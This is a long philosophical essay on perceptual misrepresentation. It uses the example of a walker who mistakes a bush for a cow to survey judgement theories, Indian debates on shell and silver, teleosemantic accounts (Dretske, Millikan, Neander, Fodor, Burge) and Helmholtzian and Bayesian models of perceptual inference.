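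Genone objects that it is often unclear what people would judge without their background knowledge, since they need some of it to reach any conclusion. If the walker forgot that he had planted the bush, he might judge it to be a cow. If he also forgot that cows graze in that field, he might judge it to be a boulder. Armstrong does not specify how much the walker should forget.

Kathrin Glüer holds that experiences are beliefs about how things look. On her view, the informed viewer believes that the lines *look* unequal and that they *are* equal. These beliefs are consistent, but both are also true, so her theory removes the conflict by giving up the claim that the experience is inaccurate. Like Genone, she attributes the error to further beliefs.

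Byrne (2021), in *Concepts, Belief, and Perception*, accepts the conflict. He thinks perceiving involves believing, so the informed viewer believes both that the lines are equal and that they are unequal. She can stop the second belief from guiding what she says and does, but she cannot get rid of it. Byrne compares it to a delusion, which may also persist despite the evidence and have little influence on a person's other reasoning.

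Byrne's main argument concerns simpler animals. Bees can learn to fly through mazes and to tell two objects from three, so he thinks it natural to credit them with knowledge, and therefore with belief. Such animals never resist believing that things are as they appear, so they would have gained nothing by evolving a separate step of acceptance, which the Stoics called assent. Since evolution works by small changes, Byrne expects that people inherited the same arrangement and later acquired the ability to inhibit some of the resulting beliefs. He admits that the argument is hardly decisive.

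Byrne rejects premise 3 but accepts something close to the argument's conclusion, since he holds that the experience misrepresents the lines and that a false belief is part of it. How this applies to the bush depends on whether vision can represent something as a cow. Byrne mentions Thomas Reid, who thought that when a man takes a counterfeit guinea for a real one, his senses convey only its colour and shape, and do so accurately. If vision likewise conveys only a dark, rounded shape, the belief involved in seeing the bush was true. If vision can represent cows, the planter may believe that there is a cow by the hedge even as he walks past without putting his dog on the lead.

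Helton (2015), in *Two Worlds, One Mind*, argues that the state which persists in known illusions cannot be a belief. People ought to revise any belief when they have strong enough evidence against it, and she holds that they must be able to revise whatever they ought to revise. But no evidence stops people from representing the lines in the Müller-Lyer figure as unequal, however often they see it. Byrne denies that beliefs always respond to evidence. His example is a man who trembles in a hanging cage that he has every reason to think safe. Byrne says the man may well believe he is in danger.

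Helton's principle that "ought" implies "can" is open to doubt here. A man who believes that his neighbours are spying on him ought to give up that belief, even if no evidence would persuade him to. But Byrne faces a difficulty that does not depend on the principle. A belief normally affects what a person says, expects and is willing to bet on. If the informed viewer inhibits all these effects, it is hard to see what calling her state a belief adds to saying that the lines look unequal to her. The animals do not help Byrne, because their perceptions do guide their actions.

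### The shell and the silver

Indian philosophers debated perceptual error for centuries, often using the example of someone who mistakes a piece of shell for silver. Most schools asked what the apparent silver was. Madhyamaka Buddhists, for instance, said that it did not exist. The followers of Prabhakara, who belonged to the Mimamsa school of Vedic interpretation, denied that the person had a false cognition.

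On their account, the person perceives something bright on the ground, and its shine reminds him of silver he has seen before, but he does not notice that he is remembering. Neither the perception nor the memory is false, since there is something bright on the ground and silver is as he remembers it. His only mistake is failing to distinguish the two. Similarly, the walker perceived a dark shape and remembered cows, and Antony perceived shadows and remembered Freya, whom she had seen on the same lawn shortly before.

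Prabhakara's followers go further than the judgement thesis, on which at least the walker's belief is false. They hold that even "that is a cow" expresses a true perception and a true memory, which the walker has conflated.

The Nyaya school, which specialised in logic and the theory of knowledge, replied that this cannot explain why the person reaches for the shell. Seeing something bright and remembering silver gives him no reason to pick up the object in front of him. He will reach for it only if he takes it to be silver, which requires a single cognition that presents the shell as silver. That cognition is false because the silver, though real, is somewhere else, and memory connects it with the object in front of him. Vachaspati Mishra described such an error as mistaking one real thing for another.

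Prabhakara's followers can say that failing to notice a difference is enough to produce action. A woman may take the wrong umbrella from a stand only because she does not notice that it isn't hers. But suppose the shell reminds the person of tin as well as silver, and he has no use for tin. He has not noticed that the shell differs from either metal. If overlooking its difference from silver makes him reach for it, overlooking its difference from tin should make him leave it alone. The obvious explanation is that he took it to be silver and not tin.

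The Nyaya argument is therefore good, but it shows only that the person is in some false state by the time he reaches for the shell, and that state could be a judgement. Someone who knows the object is a shell will leave it on the ground, however silvery it looks, so the argument from action does not apply to known illusions. The Müller-Lyer lines are also hard for Prabhakara's followers to explain, because a viewer need not be remembering a longer line. Even if she were, learning to tell the memory from the figure would not make the lines look equal.

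## Misrepresentation without judgement: biological and learned functions

The Nyaya philosophers inferred that someone who reaches for a shell must have taken it for silver. A frog will shoot out its tongue at a small dark pellet flicked past it, as it does at a fly. If this is an error, it is probably not an error of judgement, since few people think that frogs make judgements. Supporters of the function view say that the frog's visual system misrepresents the pellet because of the function such systems serve in frogs.

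Anyone who holds that misrepresentation doesn't require judgement needs to explain how a state in a frog's brain gets an accuracy condition without anyone interpreting it. Flies cause the state, but causation alone can't explain this, because if the state represented whatever caused it, it could never be wrong.

### Cow or bush at dusk

Smoke in a forest means fire, and certain spots mean measles. Philosophers call this natural meaning, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that it cannot be false. If Colleen's spots mean that she has measles, then she has measles. But the sentence "Colleen has measles" can be false, and so can the thought.

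Suppose that a certain state, C, occurs in the walker's brain whenever he sees a cow. On a crude causal theory, C means whatever causes it. The trouble comes in a few steps:

1. C means whatever causes it.
2. Cows cause C, and so do bushes at dusk.
3. So C means *cow or bush at dusk*.
4. The thing by the hedge is a bush at dusk.
5. So C is accurate.

If a boulder in fog causes C tomorrow, C will turn out to have meant *cow or bush at dusk or boulder in fog*. Each apparent mistake adds its cause to the list of things C means, so the walker can never be wrong. Jerry Fodor named this the *disjunction problem*, after the logical term for a statement formed with "or". The list soon becomes absurd, because a drug, an electrode or the question "Which animal moos?" might also cause C.

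Perhaps C's meaning should depend only on what causes it in good conditions. In daylight at twenty metres, only cows cause C, so C would mean *cow*. Fodor replied in 1984 that this does not settle what C means at dusk. It might mean *cow* by day and *cow or bush* at dusk. Choosing the daytime meaning because the walker recognises cows correctly by day would be circular, since correct recognition is what the account is supposed to explain.

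### What a state is for

The same entry describes a column of mercury in a glass tube. Its height depends mainly on temperature but also slightly on air pressure, so people could use it as a thermometer or a pressure gauge. A change in pressure can make the thermometer read wrongly, as a change in temperature can with the pressure gauge. The same causes affect the mercury's height in both uses, but the tube's function determines which of them lead to errors.

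People gave the tube its function, so its intentionality is derived. A theory of original intentionality needs functions that do not depend on anyone's intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), most philosophers who take this approach, known as *teleosemantics*, define functions by their history. Roughly, an organ's function is whatever earlier organs of its type did that led natural selection to favour them. Hearts pump blood and make a noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. An organ can have a function it cannot perform, as when a damaged pineal gland cannot secrete the hormone melatonin. Many of these philosophers think learning can also create functions, and training may do the same for an artificial network.

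If C has the function of occurring in response to cows, it misrepresents when a bush triggers it. In a similar example from an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, you glimpse crumpled paper blowing down the street and see it as a cat. The entry distinguishes the representation (a state of your brain), its *target* (the paper) and its content (*cat*). The error is a mismatch between target and content. Teleosemantics mainly explains the content, so it needs a further account of why the paper, or the bush, is the target.

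### Dretske and the magnetic bacteria

Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Feser (2010) explains the idea with Dretske's example of a faulty doorbell. When it rings by itself, we still take the ringing to mean that someone is at the door, because that is what doorbells are for.

For an example from nature, Dretske used aquatic bacteria that contain tiny magnets. Frankel (1981) explains in *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria* that these magnets align the bacteria with the earth's magnetic field, whose lines slope into the ground, so the bacteria reach the mud by swimming along them. Oxygen harms the species Dretske discussed, and the mud contains little of it. If someone holds a bar magnet above the bacteria, they swim up towards the oxygen and die. This looks like what Dretske called "nature's way of making a mistake".

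But Dretske saw a difficulty in his 1986 paper "Misrepresentation". The magnets helped earlier bacteria to find oxygen-free water *by* lining them up with the local magnetic field. We could say that the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free water, in which case the bar magnet causes an error. We could equally say that their function is to indicate the direction of the local field. The bacteria then line up correctly with the altered field, so they misrepresent nothing, even though they die.

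Giving the bacteria a second way to find the mud, such as detecting dim light, would not help, because their inner state might then have the function of indicating *magnetic north or dim light*. Dretske's solution was to require learning. A walker can learn to recognise cows by their outline, their smell, fresh dung or the sound of a bell, and can keep learning new signs. Because the list of signs is not fixed, it cannot serve as an alternative content for C, and what the signs have in common is that they are signs of cows.

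This requirement would rule out errors in perceptual systems that work from birth. By 1988 Dretske seems to have dropped it as a general condition, although he still thought a state could acquire the kind of content that explains behaviour only through learning. In Stich's summary, conditioning makes an inner indicator of some feature cause a movement *because* it indicates that feature, and indicating the feature then becomes the indicator's function. Dretske counts the resulting state as a belief, or at least a proto-belief. A defender of the judgement thesis could therefore accept much of what he says about learned errors.

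Fodor also doubted that learning removes the disjunction. Suppose a child learns to recognise cows from a parent and then mistakes the bush for one. If the child had seen the bush at dusk during the last lesson, the bush would have caused C then too, so we could equally say that the child learned *cow or bush at dusk*. Replying that the parent would have corrected the child relies on what the parent meant to teach. Consequences can provide some correction whatever anyone intends. A calf that tries to suckle from a bush gets no milk, and this weakens its response to bushes. But if the calf never tries, we have to rely on what would have happened if it had. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, and Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, both conclude that Dretske's combination of indication and function does not succeed.

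### Millikan on users

Ruth Millikan explains what a signal represents by how an organism uses it. On her theory, a representation passes from a *producer* to a *consumer*, which evolution or learning has fitted to work together. The representation's content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to do its job in the way earlier consumers succeeded in doing it.

When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, nearby beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger, so a splash means that there is danger at that place and time. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) gives a similar account of vervet monkeys, which run into trees on hearing one alarm call, look up on hearing another and look down on hearing a third. These responses suit leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, and the predator that each response suits determines what the call means.

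On this theory, a beaver's splash can mean *danger* even if false alarms far outnumber true ones. Suppose a dive uses 1 unit of energy and diving from real danger brings a benefit equal to 50 units. If *p* is the proportion of splashes that occur in danger, diving is worthwhile on average when 50*p* > 1, or when *p* is above 2 per cent. Dretske's definition of indication is far stricter because it requires the signal to guarantee what it indicates in the right background conditions.

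Millikan calls the frog's visual system the producer of a state, and the mechanism that shoots out its tongue the consumer. The consumer's function is to feed the frog, and in the past it succeeded when food was there. She concludes that the state means *food is there*, so it is false when a pellet triggers it.

Critics think this attributes too much to the frog. An infected fly would not have helped the frog's ancestors either, so perhaps the content should be *uninfected food*. Millikan replies that the frog's visual state could mean that only if its visual system were sensitive to signs of infection, and it isn't. The reply is reasonable, but it moves her towards the view that content depends on what the visual system can detect.

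Paul Pietroski pressed the same worry with imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some of them an enjoyable brain state caused by red things. Every morning these kimu climb a hill to see the red sunrise, and so happen to avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because of this. On Millikan's theory, the state means that the place is free of snorf, even though a kimu might never have seen one and would happily walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result. Being nutritious is not visible, so she asks how a tortoise could represent something as food if animals could represent only what causes their perceptual states. The question is fair, but a tortoise's experience of eating could connect the look of a plant with its food value, whereas the kimu have nothing comparable to connect red with snorf.

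### Neander on detectors

Karen Neander holds that a perceptual state represents what the visual system has the function of responding to. A frog's visual system responds to small, dark, moving things. It cannot respond to nutritional value as such, so natural selection cannot have favoured it for doing so. On her theory, the state means roughly *something small, dark and moving is there*, so it is true of the pellet.

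The philosopher Frances Egan thinks that Neander's account of toads should end this dispute within teleosemantics. Her symposium paper, *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, describes the research Neander used, which found that toads turn towards worm-like shapes moving lengthwise. T5-2 cells in the midbrain respond to this pattern and trigger the turn. Prey that doesn't present the pattern has no such effect.

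Manolo Martinez has proposed a third content. He thinks the frog's state represents the natural kind that explains why being small, dark, moving and nutritious so often go together, which gives something like *a fly is there*. The choice of content affects which of the frog's responses are mistakes:

| Content of the frog's state | Fly | Edible beetle | Pellet | Experimenter's hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
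| *A fly is there* (Martinez) | true | false | false | false |
| *Food is there* (Millikan) | true | true | false | false |
| *Something small, dark and moving is there* (Neander) | true | true | true | false |

Frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, snap at hands and even at their own limbs. On Neander's theory, healthy systems can also misrepresent. A grey patch may look reddish because of the colours around it, and the brain state for red would then misrepresent the patch.

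Neander still has to explain why the walker's visual system represents anything as distant as a hedge, since light always reaches his eye first. Martinez's review of Neander's 2017 book, *A Mark of the Mental*, illustrates her answer with a cow. The visual system has the function of responding to cows by responding to patterns of light, but not of responding to patterns of light by responding to cows, so its content is the cow rather than the light. Martinez doubts that Neander can combine this with her insistence on what a system can actually discriminate. In a chain from a cow to light to a brain state, the brain state cannot carry more information about the cow than about the light.

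The word "by" also raises a problem for her treatment of the bush. If the walker's visual system responds only to visible features, it responded correctly to a dark, rounded shape, and the mistake came later. But if it can respond to cows by responding to light, perhaps it can also respond to cows by responding to their shape. In that case C means *cow*, and the visual system was wrong. Martinez raises this problem for toads, noting that the scientists who first described the frog's detectors in 1959 called them a system for detecting "an accessible bug".

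On Millikan's theory, whether the bush caused an error depends on how the walker uses C. If he uses it to decide when to put a dog on its lead, the bush caused an error, because the lead is useful near a cow but pointless near a bush. If he used C only to avoid walking into things, it would work equally well for a bush or a cow, and might be true of both.

### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor distrusted appeals to evolution and tried to solve his problem without functions. Lancaster University's *Fodor*, a set of course notes, explains his idea of *robustness*, which is that a symbol can mean *cow* even though other things also cause it. He thought this was possible because those other causes depend on cows:

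1. Cows cause C, and bushes at dusk do too.
2. If cows did not cause C, bushes would not cause it either, because a bush causes C only when the walker mistakes it for a cow.
3. If bushes stopped causing C, perhaps because the walker had learned to recognise them, cows would still cause it.
4. So the bush's power to cause C depends on the cow's, but the cow's does not depend on the bush's.
5. Therefore, C means *cow*.

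Fodor called this *asymmetric dependence*. The dependence must hold at a single time, not just between earlier and later events. Pavlov's dog salivates at a bell only because it first salivated at food, but its salivating does not mean *food*.

On this theory, the walker can be wrong about bushes even if bushes have caused most of his Cs. The theory has more trouble with causes that act directly on the brain. As Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected, an electrode could cause C whether or not cows could. Light on the retina is also a problem, because if cows changed colour overnight, they might stop causing C while the old patterns of light would still cause it. The cow's power to cause C therefore seems to depend on those patterns, which suggests that C is about light. Fodor can reply that C does not depend on any one pattern, since many patterns and sounds can cause it, but then C may not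 depend on any one thing.

The second step is the weakest. C is a physical event in the brain, and a dark, rounded shape might cause it even in a country that had never had cows. Fodor needs a reason why bushes cause C only because they resemble cows. The natural reason, that the walker mistakes them for cows, assumes the error the theory was meant to explain.

### Burge on constancy

Tyler Burge objects that teleosemantics finds representation nearly everywhere. Millikan's theory arguably implies that every living thing represents. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Burge argues that we should attribute representations to an organism only if doing so helps explain what it does. For bacteria, a description of the magnets and the swimming fully explains what they do. On his account, perception begins with *constancies*, which are capacities to track a feature of the world while the stimulation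 from it changes.

A light-sensitive cell has no constancy. A lamp of 10 candela at 1 m and a lamp of 40 candela at 2 m both give 10 lux at the cell, because illumination equals the lamp's intensity divided by the square of its distance. The cell responds identically to both. If one lamp moves away, the cell's response falls, although the lamp is as bright as before. The amount of light arriving at the cell explains all these responses, so there is no reason to say that the cell was wrong about the lamp.

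Size constancy is different because we cannot explain it by saying that the visual system's state varies with the image. When a cow 1.4 m tall walks from 20 m away to 40 m away, the visual angle it fills shrinks from about 4 degrees to 2. The cow still looks roughly the same height, because the visual system takes distance into account. The system's state has stayed roughly constant, as the cow's height has, while the image has halved, so the state is plausibly about height.

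The system can then get the height wrong. If it registers the cow as farther away than it is, it will also register the cow as taller than it is, by the rule connecting size and distance that Descartes used. The eye has received the image correctly, but the perceptual state is accurate only if the cow is as tall as the system registers it to be. The cow is shorter than that, so the state is inaccurate even if the walker has judged nothing.

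In *Shape, Perspective, and What Is and Is Not Perceived* (2022), Burge and Burge defend the scientific view behind this account, that vision represents objects rather than the images they cast on the retina. People perceive a tilted plate, like the critical realists' tilted penny, as round. Morales, Bax and Firestone had argued in 2020 that people also perceive an elliptical "perspectival shape". In their experiments, people took longer to tell an ellipse from a tilted circle with the same outline than from a circle facing them. Burge and Burge reply that the tilted circle also differed in shading and in its visible edge, so the similar outlines may not have caused the delay. If the experimenters had removed all such differences, nobody could have done the task. So the elliptical look of a tilted plate is not good evidence that vision gets the plate's shape wrong.

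Some supporters of teleosemantics have adopted Burge's requirement. Peter Schulte suggests that a state is a sensory representation only if the system that produces it has constancies, though function still helps to determine what the state represents. This would exclude Dretske's bacteria, and would include the frog only if its visual system kept track of something such as the real size of prey as the image changed. But even with a constancy, there may be several candidates for what the system tracks, and philosophers disagree about whether constancies solve the problem of distant objects.

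### When functions do not settle the content

Natural selection rarely favours a trait for just one effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories describes antelopes whose altered haemoglobin took up more oxygen. This let them live on higher ground, where they ate better and survived longer. All these effects helped the trait spread, so it is hard to say which is its function. Likewise, the frog's detector responded to small dark things, which helped the frog catch them and so get fed.

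Millikan and Neander each give a rule for choosing, but their rules give different answers. Daniel Dennett thinks some freedom of interpretation is unavoidable. According to Millikan's *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, he holds that we read purposes into nature much as we read them into people. If he is right, natural functions cannot give the frog an intentionality wholly independent of interpreters. Opinions about the whole project also differ. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* reports its author's view that Dretske, Millikan and Fodor had made important progress, but also reports that three philosophers with ties to Rutgers University said nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem.

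Indeterminate content does not always make error indeterminate. The frog that snaps at a hand is wrong on all three readings in the table, so we can say that it misrepresents the hand without choosing among them. The pellet is harder because snapping at it is an error on some readings but not others. Many of the interesting errors are like the pellet, which is a problem for the function view. The walker's C, for example, was false if it meant *cow* and true if it meant *dark, rounded thing*.

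### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical replica of himself produced by an accidental collision of particles. Suppose a replica of the walker appears at the gate in the same way at dusk, looks at the bush, says "There's a cow over there" and goes the long way round. The replica has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on a historical theory none of its states has a function. The theory therefore implies that it has not misperceived the bush or even formed a false belief about it.

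Many people find this incredible. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* expresses their reaction by adapting Shylock's speech from Shakespeare, asking "Doesn't Swampman have eyes?" and "Doesn't he laugh if you tickle him?" Neander replies that we are used to finding functions in anything so intricately organised, and that this habit misleads us about a creature with no history. Millikan compares content to water, since people in 1700 could imagine water that was not H₂O even though no such thing was possible. David Papineau says his theory is about what representation is in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen.

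None of these replies easily accounts for experience. If experience depends only on the present state of the brain, a replica looking at the Müller-Lyer lines will have an experience in which they look unequal. It is hard to see how the lines could look unequal to the replica unless its experience were about length. A supporter of a historical theory must therefore deny either that experience depends only on the present state of the brain or that an experience has to be about anything.

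Bence Nanay's *Teleosemantics without Etiology* replaces historical functions with ones that need no history. Roughly, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. The replica's states could then have functions at once, though Nanay limits the theory to representations that guide action, and critics have attacked his definition of function. On theories where learning can create functions, the replica would start to acquire them as soon as it learned anything, but that would be too late to account for the bush case.

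Theories that explain content by appeal to history may also be unable to account for errors that everyone makes. In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, Mendelovici (2012) supposes that nothing is really coloured. Our colour experiences would then misrepresent objects in the same way every time, but no past successes could have given any of them the content *red*. On theories like Dretske's and Millikan's, the experiences would instead represent some property that objects do have, and so would be accurate.

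The function view can explain the sun's looking too small, an example that worried Descartes, more easily than it can explain colour. The sun has never looked its true size to anyone, but the state that represents its size belongs to a family of states that usually represent the sizes of nearer things correctly. If a state gets its content from the rule that connects the whole family with sizes, one member can be false every time it occurs. This explanation is not available for colour if nothing is coloured, because then no state that represents something as coloured is ever correct.

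### A stopped heart is not false

A heart that stops has failed to perform its function, but nobody would call it false. So a failed function is not enough for misrepresentation, and the function view also needs an account of what else is required.

One answer is that a representation has the function of corresponding to something. But Millikan's own example of a chameleon shows that this is too weak. The chameleon has a mechanism for matching its skin to whatever it is sitting on. If the skin stays green on brown bark, the mechanism has failed, but it sounds odd to say that the skin is false. Millikan can add that a representation must also be used as a sign, and nothing in the chameleon uses the skin as a sign of the bark's colour. Melatonin meets this further condition, since the pineal gland produces it at night and other parts of the body respond with sleepiness. When a traveller from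 London secretes it in the middle of a Sydney morning, one could say that the melatonin falsely represents the time as night. But calling the melatonin badly timed explains the traveller's sleepiness just as well, which is why Burge's demand for explanatory value matters.

Egan distinguishes a mistake from a malfunction in another way. An adding machine that receives 57 and 43 should end in a state that stands for 100. If it ends in a state that stands for 99, it has made a mistake. If someone hits it with a hammer and it ends in a state that stands for no number, it has merely malfunctioned. Egan argues that we can draw this distinction without knowing the machine's history, because it depends on the mathematical function the machine computes and on which states stand for which numbers. Similarly, she thinks researchers can use what a toad's cells respond to now to explain how it catches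 prey, regardless of what natural selection favoured.

Egan's distinction is useful, but something has to make addition the right description of the machine. If we assigned numbers to its states differently, the output 99 could be correct. Egan begins with a task at which the system succeeds, such as detecting edges or grasping objects, and asks what computation explains the success. A supporter of the function view can reply that counting one effect as a success already treats the system as being *for* something. Egan can answer that researchers choose which capacity to explain, but then the standard of correctness may depend on their choice.

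Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think that teleosemantics cannot explain why a failed function would count as a falsehood. They accept that functions relate organisms to their surroundings, but deny that this relation amounts to content. Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, reply that the objection combines two demands: that content be capable of truth or falsity, and that it distinguish between different ways of representing the same thing. The objection works only if teleosemantics has to meet both. The first demand is the important one for the frog, because its state could be wrong about the pellet even if nothing in the frog distinguished *food* from *what frogs eat*.

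### Concessions to both sides

Supporters of the function view agree with Holt and Kant that reception is never false, since a state that merely varies with its causes cannot be wrong about them. They also accept that no one can fairly criticise a frog for snapping at a pellet. But they hold that a state can be false even if no one puts anything forward as true. They can also explain why some states with content are like beliefs and others are like hopes, which content alone does not explain. Millikan distinguishes states whose function is to match the world from states whose function is to change it. The frog's state may have both functions, since it registers food and also triggers the tongue strike.

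Defenders of the perceptual-content view can explain misrepresentation that occurs before judgement, but their explanation does not depend on experience. A frog's visual system could misrepresent a hand even if frogs had no conscious experience. Likewise, if an informed viewer's visual system represents the Müller-Lyer lines as different in length, that state is false whatever she believes. To conclude that her *experience* is false, defenders also need a premise linking how the lines look to the content of that state.

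## How a perceptual system settles on one interpretation

The function view can explain why a state in the walker's brain means *cow*, but not how a dark, rounded shape put his brain into that state when the light from the hedge fitted a bush just as well. The German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz (1821–1894) thought that after light arrives, and before a thing looks any particular way, the perceiver does something like reasoning without noticing it. If that reasoning is a kind of judging, defenders of the judgement thesis can trace even the cow-like look of the bush to a judgement.

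### Helmholtz's unconscious inferences

If you press on the side of your closed eye, you see a glow. An electric current through the eye has a similar effect. In *The Facts in Perception*, an address he gave in Berlin in 1878, Helmholtz concludes from such cases that a sensation is a *sign* of its cause and not an image of it. An image has to resemble its object, but a sign only has to occur whenever the same sort of thing acts on us in the same circumstances. If a certain berry turns red as it becomes sweet, we will regularly find the colour and the taste together. We can learn that law even if neither sensation resembles anything in the berry.

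Perceivers therefore have to learn what their sensations are signs of. Helmholtz compares this to learning a first language. A child learns what words mean from examples, forgets the examples, and later understands speech without effort. He describes perception as an inference with two premises. The major premise comes from a long series of past experiences, which the perceiver has forgotten and may never have put into words. The minor premise is the new sense impression. The walker's inference would go roughly like this:

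1. Dark, rounded shapes of that size by a hedge have usually been cows.
2. There is such a shape by the hedge.
3. So there is a cow by the hedge.

Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, because "usually" allows exceptions. Helmholtz made this kind of mistake as a boy in Potsdam, when he saw people high up in a church tower, took them for dolls and asked his mother to reach up and get them. Gigerenzer (2012), in *Unconscious Inferences*, calls such inferences "smart bets".

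Some of Helmholtz's opponents held that perceivers are born with part of this knowledge, and pointed out that many animals move about confidently as soon as they hatch. Helmholtz replied that simpler animals learn faster, but admitted that hardly anyone knew what guided newly hatched animals. This dispute makes little difference to the walker's case, because he did not choose the first premise and could not have stated it at the gate, whether it came from his own past or from his ancestors'.

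### The bush and the cow in numbers

Many vision scientists now put Helmholtz's idea in terms of probability. Bayes's rule gives the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence (the *posterior*). The posterior depends on how probable the hypothesis was beforehand (the *prior*) and on how probable the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true (the *likelihoods*).

Suppose that the large thing by the hedge is a cow with probability 0.3 and a bush with probability 0.7. At dusk, a cow produces the dim outline that the walker sees with probability 0.6, and a bush does so with probability 0.2. Then

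*P*(cow, given the outline) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18/0.32 ≈ 0.56.

A cow is three times as likely as a bush to produce the outline, just enough to outweigh the greater number of bushes.

Out of 1,000 such evenings, there would be a cow by the hedge on 300 and a bush on 700. The outline would appear on 180 of the cow evenings and 140 of the bush evenings. A system that outputs "cow" whenever the probability of a cow exceeds 0.5 would do so on all 320 evenings with the outline and be wrong on 140, one of which was the walker's. If it has to answer, it cannot do better with this information, since "bush" would be wrong on 180.

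A system that requires a probability of 0.8 will withhold its answer on all 320 evenings. It will never mistake a bush for a cow from this outline, but it will also fail to report 180 cows. The better threshold depends on how much a wrong answer matters compared with a right one. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4 and withholding an answer scores 0, answering "cow" gains points on average only when the probability is above 0.8. If a wrong answer loses only 1 point, the threshold falls to 0.5. Developers of language models face a similar choice about when a model should decline to answer.

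Instead of guessing or staying silent, a system can gather more evidence. Helmholtz regarded each voluntary movement as an experiment that tests whether we have understood what we see. Suppose the walker takes a few steps and sees sky through the middle of the shape. If this would happen with probability 0.05 for a cow and 0.5 for a bush, whatever the outline, the probability of a cow drops from 0.56 to about 0.11 and that of a bush rises to about 0.89. Both systems could then output "bush".

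### Whether the 0.56 was an error

The output "cow" was false because the object was a bush. The number behind that output is harder to fault. A forecaster who gives a 56 per cent chance of rain has not said anything false if the day stays dry.

The figure of 0.56 would be wrong if it came from a *wrong model*. Suppose the farmer has moved most of the herd indoors, so that the thing by the hedge is now a cow only one time in ten. The correct posterior is 0.06/0.24, or 0.25. A system that still starts from 0.3 will give 0.56, which overstates how often that outline comes from a cow. A model may also omit a possibility, such as a boulder, and then no amount of evidence about outlines will lead the system to identify one.

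A system may instead have the right model but give a *poorly calibrated probability*. A system is well calibrated if a cow is there on 56 per cent of the occasions when it gives 0.56, and similarly for its other numbers. Suppose a fault in the calculation turns 0.56 into 0.9. This is above the cautious system's threshold of 0.8, so the system calls all 140 bushes cows. But calibration alone does not make a system useful. A system that ignored the outline and gave 0.3 every evening would be perfectly calibrated over the 1,000 evenings, although it could not tell a cow from a bush.

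The walker's case, as described, involves only a *wrong report*. The model was right and the probability was well calibrated, but the output was false.

Someone could reply that 0.56 was still somewhat inaccurate, because the ideal number for a bush is 0. A common measure squares the distance from the ideal, which gives 0.32 for 0.56 and 0.81 for 0.9. This is a sensible way to score forecasters, but by the same measure a cautious friend who put the chance of a cow at 10 per cent was also slightly inaccurate, and nobody would say that the friend had mistaken the bush for a cow.

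So the model gets nothing plainly wrong about the bush until a single answer replaces the probabilities. The walker did not see a 56 per cent chance of a cow, and his visual system seems to have settled on one interpretation before he had any opinion about it. This supports the judgement thesis only if settling on an interpretation counts as judging. A line drawing of a transparent cube shows more clearly that it does not. The drawing looks now like a cube seen from above and now like one seen from below. The viewer's visual system settles on one interpretation and then the other, while she believes throughout that she is looking at flat lines on paper. Her visual system can therefore settle on an interpretation without her judging that it is true.

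### Good guesses and illusions

Some vision scientists would not call the winning interpretation an error either. *The Nature of Illusions* (Tyler, 2022) discusses their case and connects it with the Bayesian idea that illusions come from strategies well suited to the natural world. One of these scientists, Rogers, uses the example of the Ames room, a lopsided room built to look rectangular through a peephole. Two people of the same height standing in its far corners look strikingly different in size. Rogers argues that this is not an illusion, because nothing in the light at the peephole indicates the room's true shape.

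Rogers's argument shows that the visual system did as well as it could with the input it received. But a system can do that and still be wrong, as this one is on 140 of the 320 evenings. If the best available answer could never be false, the walker would not have been mistaken in calling the bush a cow.

Tyler replies to Rogers that viewers can check, because the two people can walk to the middle of the room, where they are the same height, and then swap corners. He proposes that an illusion is an experience that the perceiver can verify to be aberrant using the same sense. This improves on the idea that an illusion is an incoherence someone has discovered, because the check only has to be possible. Tyler also says that an experience that can't be verified is neither true nor illusory. However, if lightning destroyed a bush before anyone could check what it was, it would still have been a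 bush and not a cow.

The psychologist Daniele Zavagno (2023), in *Illusion as a Cognitive Clash Rooted in Perception*, drops the idea of error and holds that an illusion is a clash between what a person sees and what she believes she should be seeing. This describes someone who has just measured the Müller-Lyer lines and found them equal. But the lines look just as unequal to someone who has never measured them and so has no such clash. Explaining the clash also brings back the question of whether the look of the lines has an accuracy condition, because the belief that they are equal can conflict with how they look only if they look unequal.

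### Whether the inference is a judgement

Helmholtz's inference resembles a judgement because it uses information from the past and may reach a false conclusion. He thought it was the foundation of everything we properly call thought. But the perceiver's knowledge does not affect it. Helmholtz gave the example of a sunset in his *Handbook of Physiological Optics*. We see the sun sink behind a stationary horizon, although we know that the horizon is moving, and no argument changes what we see.

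Zavagno makes a similar point against theories that explain illusions by interpretation. If past knowledge shapes what we see, he asks, why does the brain not correct itself once we understand the illusion? A Bayesian can answer that the visual system does not use this knowledge as a premise. Its assumptions are based on many ordinary scenes, and a person's belief about one figure on a page may be unable to change them. This is a good explanation of why illusions persist, but if judgements must be answerable to reasons, an inference that a person's best reasons cannot affect is not a judgement.

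Helmholtz may have thought of the process as intellectual because, as the philosopher D. W. Hamlyn observes, he worked with a very simple division between sensation and intellectual processes. Whatever sensation alone could not explain had to be the work of the intellect. The category of sensation is itself doubtful. In *The Principles of Psychology*, James calls a pure sensation "an abstraction never realized in adult life", because any stimulus also sets off processes that past experience has shaped. If he is right, adult perception has no stage of bare sensation to contrast with the intellect's contribution.

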